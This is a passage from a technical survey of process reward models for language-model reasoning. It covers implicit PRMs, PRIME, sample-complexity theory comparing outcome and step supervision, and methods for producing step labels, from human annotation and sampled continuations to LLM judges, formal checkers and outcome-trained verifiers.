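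Comparisons are not essential. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained the same kind of model on solutions labelled only as right or wrong. They define the score of a complete solution $y$ as

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and minimize the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, where the label $l$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise:

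$$-\,l \log \sigma(r_\theta(y)) - (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)$$

This trains an ordinary outcome reward model in an unusual form. The log-ratio for the first $t$ steps, $q_t$, then acts as a score for the unfinished solution, and $q_t - q_{t-1}$ as a score for step $t$. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM, and they prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

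The proof starts from the quantity inside the average, which is $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels their reference probabilities. Their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ add up to 1, so only the ratio for the first $t$ steps remains.

The quantity $q_t$ is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best continuations, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expected outcome. It lies between the mean outcome score and the highest one, and approaches the highest as $\beta$ shrinks. In this respect it falls between the soft and hard labels described earlier.

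The scores also depend on how hard the question is. If half of the reference model's solutions to a question are correct, training can at most double the total probability of the correct ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the average score of a correct solution from the reference model is then at most 0.035, which the loss converts to a 51% chance of being right. On a question that the reference model gets right 1% of the time, the limit is 0.23. DPO avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt, which cancels the term that depends only on the prompt. That term remains when the loss uses a right-or-wrong label for a single response.

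In tests, three language models wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and each reward model chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem. The implicit PRM trained with DPO reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, and the one trained on separate right-or-wrong labels reached 48.4%. Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the model trained on separate labels. Using an implicit PRM does not guarantee an improvement, since one trained with a different loss reached 45.7%, about the same as choosing the solution to which the untrained Llama model assigned the highest probability (45.8%).

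One result from Yuan and colleagues is evidence against treating the scores as a good training objective. In theory, an implicit PRM is the best policy for the reward it implies, given the drift penalty. DPO training made their model better at choosing between solutions, but when they had it solve the problems directly, its accuracy was 25.8%, down from 45.2% before training.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used implicit PRMs in PRIME, the method from an earlier section that keeps updating its reward model during training. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one language model, so every token initially scores zero. Each round of training then works as follows:

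1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a verifier checks them.
2. A filter removes problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The PRM scores every token, then trains on the verifier's results.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the verifier's results.

The weight for token $t$ of solution $i$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\big(r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_i\big) + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

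where $r_\phi$ is the PRM's score for a token, $b_i$ is the average token score in the other solutions to the problem, $r_o$ is the verifier's result and $K$ is the number of solutions.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. Over 240 steps, its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with the verifier alone. A longer PRIME run of 592 steps reached 43.9%. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps as the verifier alone, so training was about twice as fast even though each step took 28% longer (680 seconds against 531).

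Updating the PRM mattered. The researchers trained another PRM in advance on 500,000 extra samples and then kept it fixed. Its accuracy at telling correct solutions from wrong ones started high but fell as the policy changed, while the accuracy of PRMs that kept learning rose. Starting the PRM as a copy of the policy even worked better than starting it from the one trained in advance.

It is less clear that PRIME works by assigning credit to individual tokens. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the scores, with $\gamma = 1$ and without the averages over other solutions. Using them as a baseline gives token $t$ the weight $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$, where $q_{t-1}$ is the total score of the earlier tokens. Using them as rewards gives

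$$r_o(y) + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s) = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

The reward version did much better. The only difference is $r_\phi(y)$, the learned score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding a graded outcome score to the verifier's result. This term differs between solutions, so PRIME is not potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. The policy invariance theorem therefore does not guarantee that errors in the PRM leave the optimal policy unchanged.

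### Later criticism

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that an implicit PRM ties only the sum of its step scores to the outcome, so each step's contribution is unclear. They also argue that its scores are hard to compare across questions. Their alternative predicts the chance $h_t$ that step $t$ is the first from which the solution can no longer succeed, and multiplies $1 - h_t$ over all steps to get the probability of a correct answer.

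They retrained several kinds of reward model on the same data and used them to guide beam search, which depends directly on scores for unfinished solutions. On a standard set of competition problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 samples per problem, the implicit PRM reached 47.5%, an outcome reward model 58.1% and their own method 63.0%. The implicit PRM also scored lower than the outcome model on these problems with two larger language models, at every search size they tried. Their own method had the advantage of training on labels for the first wrong step, which the implicit PRM did not use. The outcome model did not use them either, so its lead is stronger evidence against the implicit step scores.

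How these models learn may explain part of the weakness. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one response changes another's score. The change depends on the individual tokens in both responses, so two wordings of the same step can end up with different scores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) averages token scores over each of an agent's actions, an approach a later section covers.

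## How much does it cost, in principle, to see only the outcome?

A model can learn step rewards from labels on whole trajectories, but it may need many more trajectories than if every step had its own label. The number needed seems at first to grow exponentially with the number of steps. A task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible trajectories, and a dataset of a few thousand contains almost none of them. Training may then produce a policy that follows a trajectory that isn't in the data. Step labels seem to avoid this problem, since each of the 40 combinations of step and action appears in the data many times.

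### Two measures of coverage

Coverage, which the technical literature also calls concentrability, measures how well data from one policy represent the behaviour of another. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ the policy we want to judge. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $P^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. (The step number counts as part of the state.) Then

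$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\pi_D}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P^\pi(\tau)}{P^{\pi_D}(\tau)}$$

State-action coverage, $C_{\text{sa}}$, is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the data policy did. Trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the same factor for whole trajectories. Both equal 1 when the two policies are identical, and larger numbers mean worse coverage.

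In the 20-step task, suppose the data policy chose at random and $\pi$ always takes one particular action at each step. Each of those actions appears in half the data, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The complete trajectory appears once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 1{,}048{,}576$. $C_{\text{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{traj}}$, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it.

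### Why outcome labels can be enough

Jia and colleagues, whose theorem on advantages appeared earlier, also proved that the smaller number is often the one that matters. Their method looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome label of trajectory $i$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy $\pi$ satisfies

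$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected return, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected return under the fitted rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Getting the error down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. In the 20-step example, $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$ is 16,000, while an argument from trajectory coverage would put 1,048,576 in its place. At 40 steps the two figures are 128,000 and about 1.1 trillion.

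The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The regression might overestimate the reward for an early step, underestimate it for a later one, and still predict every total correctly. A new policy could then combine the start of one trajectory with the end of another, and the errors might no longer cancel.

Shared states prevent this. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and two endings lead on from it. Let the fitted rewards be wrong by $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the openings and by $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the endings. If the totals are right for three of the four combinations, then $a_1 + b_1 = 0$, $a_1 + b_2 = 0$ and $a_2 + b_1 = 0$, so $a_2 + b_2 = 0$. The total is therefore also right for the fourth combination, which is missing from the data. The full proof extends this to noisy data. In any state that the data policy visits often, the error must be nearly the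 same for every route in and nearly the negative of that for every route out. Exceptions can occur only in states that are rare in the data, and the new policy visits those at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the data policy does.

The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of rewards, each depending only on the current state and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It covers the number of trajectories needed, not the computation needed to find the best fit. To learn a policy, Jia and colleagues fit the rewards on half the data, use them to label the other half, and pass the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. They conclude that if step supervision works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes.

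That conclusion concerns only rewards in the strict sense. In the program repair example, only the final test gives a reward, so anyone who knows this can infer every step's reward from the outcome. Most process reward models instead learn from labels for a step's correctness or value, and the theorem doesn't compare those labels with outcome labels.

### The price for data collected in advance

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the cost more exactly for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. They let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns run from 0 to $H$. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best from about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with outcome labels. They also prove that some tasks require on the order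 of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ whatever the algorithm. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so outcome labels cost one extra factor of $H$, or 50 times as many trajectories in a task of 50 steps. (With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the two figures become $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $H/\varepsilon^2$.)

The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it gives a policy a low value estimate when the data leave that value uncertain. So the data have to cover only the best policy, not every policy the agent might consider.

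In the task used to prove the lower bound, the agent moves along a fixed chain of states and at each one picks between two actions, one slightly better than the other. There is nothing to explore, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The task is hard because the label is either 0 or $H$, with the probability of $H$ proportional to the return, and one slightly better action barely changes that probability. If the label were the exact return, a single comparison of two trajectories that differ in one action would show which action was better.

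The extra factor of $H$ comes from comparing the hardest tasks for each kind of label, and the gap on a particular task can be larger or smaller. The gap vanishes when the only reward comes at the end, as in the program repair. The constant in the lower bound is tiny, at $1/1024^2$ or about one in a million. The theorem shows how the number of trajectories needed grows with the length of a task, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to collect.

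Comparisons between trajectories contain less information than scores, but both papers find that they can still be enough, with the same dependence on $H$ apart from constants that come from the preference model. Those constants can be very large. Jia and colleagues' error bound for comparisons includes a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible returns. This factor is about 7 when $V = 1$ and about 22,000 when $V = 5$. They attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes large differences hard to measure, as in the earlier example of the safe and risky actions.

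### When the agent collects its own data

In online learning the agent gathers data as it learns, so an early mistake can determine what it sees later. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with outcome labels, times a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the best state-action coverage that any single data distribution could provide for all the policies under consideration. The algorithm needs about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards.

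Fitting a reward model and then choosing the policy that scores highest under it can fail permanently. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which only the second action matters.

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only tried B has seen a total reward of 0.39, which fits both reward functions. If the regression selects the false one, B looks better than A, so the agent tries B again, learns nothing new, and never discovers that A earns 0.40. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses the reward function and the value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a high return. The true function predicts 0.40 for A, so the agent tries A and observes that return.

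Online learning can also require exponentially more episodes with outcome labels than with step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks in which the agent knows how the environment behaves and the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, known algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. With outcomes alone, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$, even to get within 0.1 of the best return.

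Two rewards can each be informative while their total isn't. If one rises whenever the other falls by the same amount, as in 0.3 + 0.7 and 0.6 + 0.4, the total stays at 1 and hides both changes. In the constructed tasks, learning from the total is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward can be flat almost everywhere, so most attempts don't indicate where to look next. This difficulty is consistent with the positive result, which measures difficulty by coverability. The step-reward algorithms succeed by exploiting the simple form of each step's reward, and the total may not have that form.

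### A combination lock

Some outcomes aren't sums at all. Ren and Xie consider an all-success objective, in which each step is right (1) or wrong (0) and the outcome is the product:

$$R(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)$$

One wrong step makes the outcome 0. With two actions per step, this is a combination lock with $H$ binary digits. At $H = 20$, only one of the 1,048,576 combinations opens the lock.

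A failed attempt rules out one combination but doesn't show which digits were wrong. If the data come from random attempts, it takes about 727,000 of them to have an even chance of seeing a single success. Ren and Xie prove that with 262,144 attempts, a quarter of the number of combinations, any learning method will, for some combination, fall short of the best policy by at least 1/8 on average. With step labels, one attempt is enough, because each digit has only two possible values and the labels show which digits are wrong. A lock that displayed the number of correct digits would also be easy, since changing one digit at a time would reveal the combination in 20 attempts. So the difficulty comes from multiplying the steps together rather than from the delay in seeing the result.

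State-action coverage in this task is only 2, yet Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because the outcome isn't a sum of rewards for single digits. A designer could make it one by including all the earlier digits in the state and giving the whole reward at the last step. But the data would then contain the right final state and action only once in about a million attempts, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to $2^{20}$.

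Random guessing is also a pessimistic assumption. A policy that gets each step right independently with probability $p$ succeeds on an $H$-step task with probability $p^H$. At $p = 0.9$ it opens the 20-digit lock 12% of the time, so a few dozen attempts would probably include several successes. Over 100 steps the same policy succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, whereas one with $p = 0.99$ succeeds 37% of the time. When only the outcome is visible, the expected number of attempts needed for one success still grows exponentially with the length of the task, but the base of the exponential is smaller for a more skilled policy.

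### How far back an outcome can reach

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to tell a good step from a bad one when $k$ further steps follow. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the situation is immediately after a good step and after a bad one, and suppose each later step preserves at most a share $\eta < 1$ of that difference. Up to a constant that depends on the tolerated error rate, the number of outcomes needed is at least

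$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{k} \Delta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

is the furthest back that $n$ outcomes can reach. For example, suppose a program is either working or broken, and each later action has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$, and after 20 more actions only 1.5% of the original difference remains.

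With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the critical horizon is about 110 steps at $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 at $\eta = 0.7$. More data help very little, since doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' equivalence proof does not extend to this setting, because coverage here worsens exponentially with task length.

How much this matters depends on what the step scores are for. In this model, the signal from an early step fades because later steps make it matter less to the result. At the 110-step horizon in the example, whether that step is good or bad changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Misjudging one such step matters little to a developer who cares only about the success rate, although many small errors can add up. It is a serious problem for someone who wants to find the false line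 in a proof. The bound also assumes that outcomes are the only evidence. A learner that could recognize working and broken programs along the way could learn from the changes between them, as TD learning does, and might need far fewer outcomes.

Intermediate checks are a compromise between labelling every step and labelling none, since a step's signal only has to last until the next check. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when every step loses the same share of the signal. With a critical horizon of 32 steps, a 200-step task needs at least six checks.

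### Long proofs and software tasks

A long written proof resembles the combination lock. One false line invalidates it, and a verdict on the whole proof doesn't identify that line. The state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the argument about shared states doesn't help here. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models treated token by token, state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. If training makes each token of a 500-token solution 10% more probable than it was under the data policy, the coverage coefficient is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

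This figure overstates the difficulty of real proofs. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and a capable model gets most steps right. The coefficient is also calculated as if two proofs that differ by one word were unrelated, whereas a good reward model should recognize the same argument in both. Training on fresh attempts by the current policy keeps the data close to that policy, but some attempts must still succeed. In a formal proof language, the checker can often report the line that fails, which gives a step label without extra annotation.

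A software task can be closer to the setting of Jia and colleagues' theorem. If the state is the current contents of the files, different histories often lead to the same state, since an agent that makes a bad edit can undo it and end up with the same files as one that never made it. A test suite that reports how many tests passed also gives a score that is closer to a sum than to a product. Both advantages depend on the designer's choices. A language-model agent normally acts on the full transcript of its session, which is different for every history, so the reward model would have to judge the files and ignore how the agent produced them. And if the only label is whether all the tests passed, a feature with 20 parts that must all work is a combination lock again.

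## Where do labels for single steps come from, and how reliable are they?

Step labels can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs, but producing them takes money or computation, and many are wrong. Most research on how to produce them uses written solutions to mathematics problems, in which a step is typically a line or a paragraph.

### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and hired labellers rated each step. Their instructions were to rate a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The ratings therefore combine correctness with progress, and a developer can decide later whether to count neutral steps as good. Labellers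 saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route.

At first, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Some solutions went on indefinitely with reasonable steps that made no progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. For the rest, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there saves work and spares labellers from deciding whether a step that follows correctly from a mistake is itself correct. It also makes the comparison with outcome labels fair, because the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

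The PRM800K team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its current PRM. The PRM must have scored at least one step of such a solution wrongly, so the labels correct a known error. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the labellers, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the model used for selection brought no further benefit in the simulation, though the team retrained it between the ten rounds of real labelling. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

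The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels for 101,599 solutions. After the team removed labels used for quality checks and labels for steps that labellers couldn't judge, about 800,000 remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Human labels contain errors too. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so those who qualified could still make many mistakes. Even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. The makers of ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, discarded 30% of their annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed too much (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*).

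### Sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with a language model called a completer. It continues the solution eight times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. If those solutions averaged ten steps, the completer wrote about 35 million continuations.

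Such labels can mark a wrong step as correct or a correct step as wrong. Suppose the problem is to find 15% of 80 and add 20, and the first step of a solution gives 15% of 80 as 14 instead of 12. Five of the eight continuations add 20 and answer 34, but three recalculate the percentage and reach the right answer, 32. The wrong step gets a hard label of 1, as if it contained no error, and a soft label of 3/8.

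On a hard geometry problem, a weak completer might succeed only 5% of the time from a correct first step. All eight continuations then fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so this correct step gets a label of 0 about two-thirds of the time, whether the label is hard or soft. When that happens, no cut-off can classify both steps correctly, because the wrong step has the higher success rate.

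Taking more samples reduces one kind of error in the hard labels and increases the other. With 64 continuations, the correct geometry step gets a 0 only 4% of the time. But a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time now gets a 1 in 96% of cases. (As an estimate of the step's value, 3/8 is perfectly reasonable, though with eight samples its standard error is about 0.17.)

Wang and colleagues checked their labels against their own judgements of 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attribute to wrong steps being labelled good. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements with more continuations. Smaller completers produced worse labels, as did a completer that hadn't trained on the questions. The 160 steps came from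 school-level problems, which a completer can usually finish after a correct step, so accuracy is probably below 86% on harder problems.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Google, made the sampling much cheaper with OmegaPRM, which they present in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. It uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer:

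1. Sample $k$ continuations from the middle of the solution.
2. If any of them reaches the right answer, treat the first half as correct and search the second half. Otherwise search the first half.
3. Repeat until only one step is left.

For a solution of $M$ steps, this takes about $k \log_2 M$ continuations instead of $kM$. With 16 steps and $k = 8$, that is 32 instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches some of them for errors in the same way. It favours continuations that reached a wrong answer from a point where most others succeeded, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method.

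The search depends on every check being right. If the completer recovers from an error 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 57% of the time, and the search then moves past the error and labels the faulty step correct. To limit such mistakes, the team removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the PRM's scores weighted a vote among 64 answers. A plain majority vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added about two percentage points. A weighted vote using a PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%. The method needs a known answer for every question.

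Researchers have reached different conclusions about hard and soft labels. Wang and colleagues found little difference between PRMs trained on the two kinds. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found hard labels clearly better, but only after removing doubtful data with a second method. As they required more of the eight continuations to succeed before counting a step as correct, the resulting PRMs got worse. A stricter rule would catch the wrong percentage above, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

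Labels from continuations may be least reliable early in a solution, where the completer has the most work left. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a PRM's scores, which were less closely related to the chance of success the further a step was from the end.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This requires no continuations and no known answer, but the PRM then learns the labeling model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the other two by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. For each set, the table gives the trained model's accuracy at choosing the best of eight solutions and its ProcessBench score, which balances finding the first error against accepting solutions that have none.

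| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Alibaba's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two sets of 860,000 examples give the cleanest comparison because they contain the same solutions with different labels. The model trained on labels from judging scored 6.4 points higher at finding errors than the one trained on labels from sampling. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored higher still with less than a third of the data, although PRM800K also differs in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions.

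The results for separate parts of ProcessBench fit the two examples above. On school-level problems, the PRM trained on Alibaba's continuations scored highest, at 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. On olympiad problems it scored only 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for the judge. It accepted only 41% of the flawless olympiad solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87%. One would expect this if the completer often fails after a correct step and so teaches the PRM to reject it. The PRM trained on continuations also found only 13% of the first errors, which suggests that many wrong steps were labeled correct. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was instead too lenient. It accepted 97% of the flawless olympiad solutions but found only 25% of the first errors.

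Since the two automatic methods make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both gave the same first error, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. The team filtered the training data for its released PRMs in the same way. These scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench, while the judge, a general model with 72 billion parameters, scored 61.2.

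### Formal checkers

In a formal language, a program can check each step exactly. Kamoi and colleagues used two such programs, Z3 for logic and Isabelle for mathematical proofs, to build a dataset called FoVer-40K. They illustrate the method with a problem that has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to show that C is true. A model writes two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
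2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

The program checks a step by testing whether its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. This is impossible for the first step, so that step is correct. The second step fails because it omits the premise that B implies C, and the premises it does cite allow B to be true and C false. It is therefore labeled 0, even though C is true and a check of the final answer would find no error.

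FoVer-40K contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, written by two small language models. Training on these formal steps also helped with ordinary written mathematics. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the chance that it scored a random correct step in ProcessBench above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. Its accuracy in choosing the best of seven solutions rose less, from 64.8% to 66.2% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 56.6% on logic.

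*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) similarly labels steps using the location of the first error reported by the compiler for Lean 4, a language for formal proofs. Such labels are exact only for what the formal text states. If a model translates a word problem into the wrong premises, every later step can pass the check and the answer can still be wrong.

### Voting among judgements

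Recent methods try to do without human labels, known answers or both. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on written checks that agreed with the majority on every step. It scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 for a PRM trained on single checks. Having the model criticize and revise its own check also beat single checks, but by less than voting on each step did.

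Giving the checking model the correct answer produced a score of 66.4, slightly worse than voting. According to Rahman and colleagues, a model given the answer tends to approve flawed steps that lead to it and reject sound steps in solutions that reach a wrong answer.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of the steps and single checks on 76%. If each check were right 76% of the time on every step, independently of the others, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The model evidently repeats many of its mistakes across checks, so voting can't remove them.

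A model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when a version of the PRM that explains its judgements supplied the reward, compared with 43.9% when it was trained on known answers. The reward was the PRM's judgement of the whole solution, so the result doesn't show that scoring steps separately helps.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses no human labels or known answers, and the model never writes out a judgement. It places a plus or minus sign after each step and reads off how probable a language model finds each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

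$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose a solution has three steps with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For steps 1 and 3 it is 0.10 and 0.11, and the probability of no error is 0.16.

Scoring each solution alone in this way gave an average of 37 on ProcessBench. The new method scores many solutions together in one long text, so that the marked solutions serve as examples for those that follow. It trains a PRM to choose the error positions that get the highest joint score, which raised the average to 48. The joint score can become very high when every solution has its error marked at the same position, wherever the real errors are, so the researchers had to add a correction for labels that are consistent but wrong.

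The trained PRM is still weaker at finding errors than the best supervised models. It did as well as an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels at choosing among eight solutions (60.1% accuracy against 60.0%). It was also harder to exploit than that PRM when used as a training reward.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) present TIPS in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Training uses GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit. So if checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training also reinforces the careful checking.

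A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on 3,200 solutions raised its ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The much larger GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 when simply asked to judge the steps, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. An implicit PRM, which also learns from outcomes alone, scored only 41.5 after training on 197,000 solutions. Written reasoning accounted for most of the gain in a second 4-billion-parameter model, which improved by 13.9 points with it but only 0.7 when it had to give its labels immediately. Training that second model to solve problems instead of judging solutions didn't improve its ProcessBench score.

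Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what was in $R$, the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$. The bound subtracts the uncertainty due to the model's error rate $P_e$ and any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a fair coin toss (1 bit), the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

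This doesn't guarantee that the model can locate an error, because reasoning that shows only that there is a mistake somewhere already contains information about the step labels and can satisfy the bound. Something like this happened with an older 7-billion-parameter model, which quickly got better at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Annotators checked 60 solutions judged by the second 4-billion-parameter model and found that it had located the first error in 47 and accurately explained it in 38 of those.

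The gains were smaller for agents that use tools. On a test of finding the first error in an agent's trajectory, the best 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail by omitting a necessary action or gathering too little evidence, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

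## Do step-level models choose better answers than outcome-level models?

Researchers usually compare process reward models (PRMs) with outcome reward models (ORMs) by having each one pick from many solutions that a language model has written for a problem. A program then checks whether the chosen solution's final answer is right.

### Best-of-N and step-guided search

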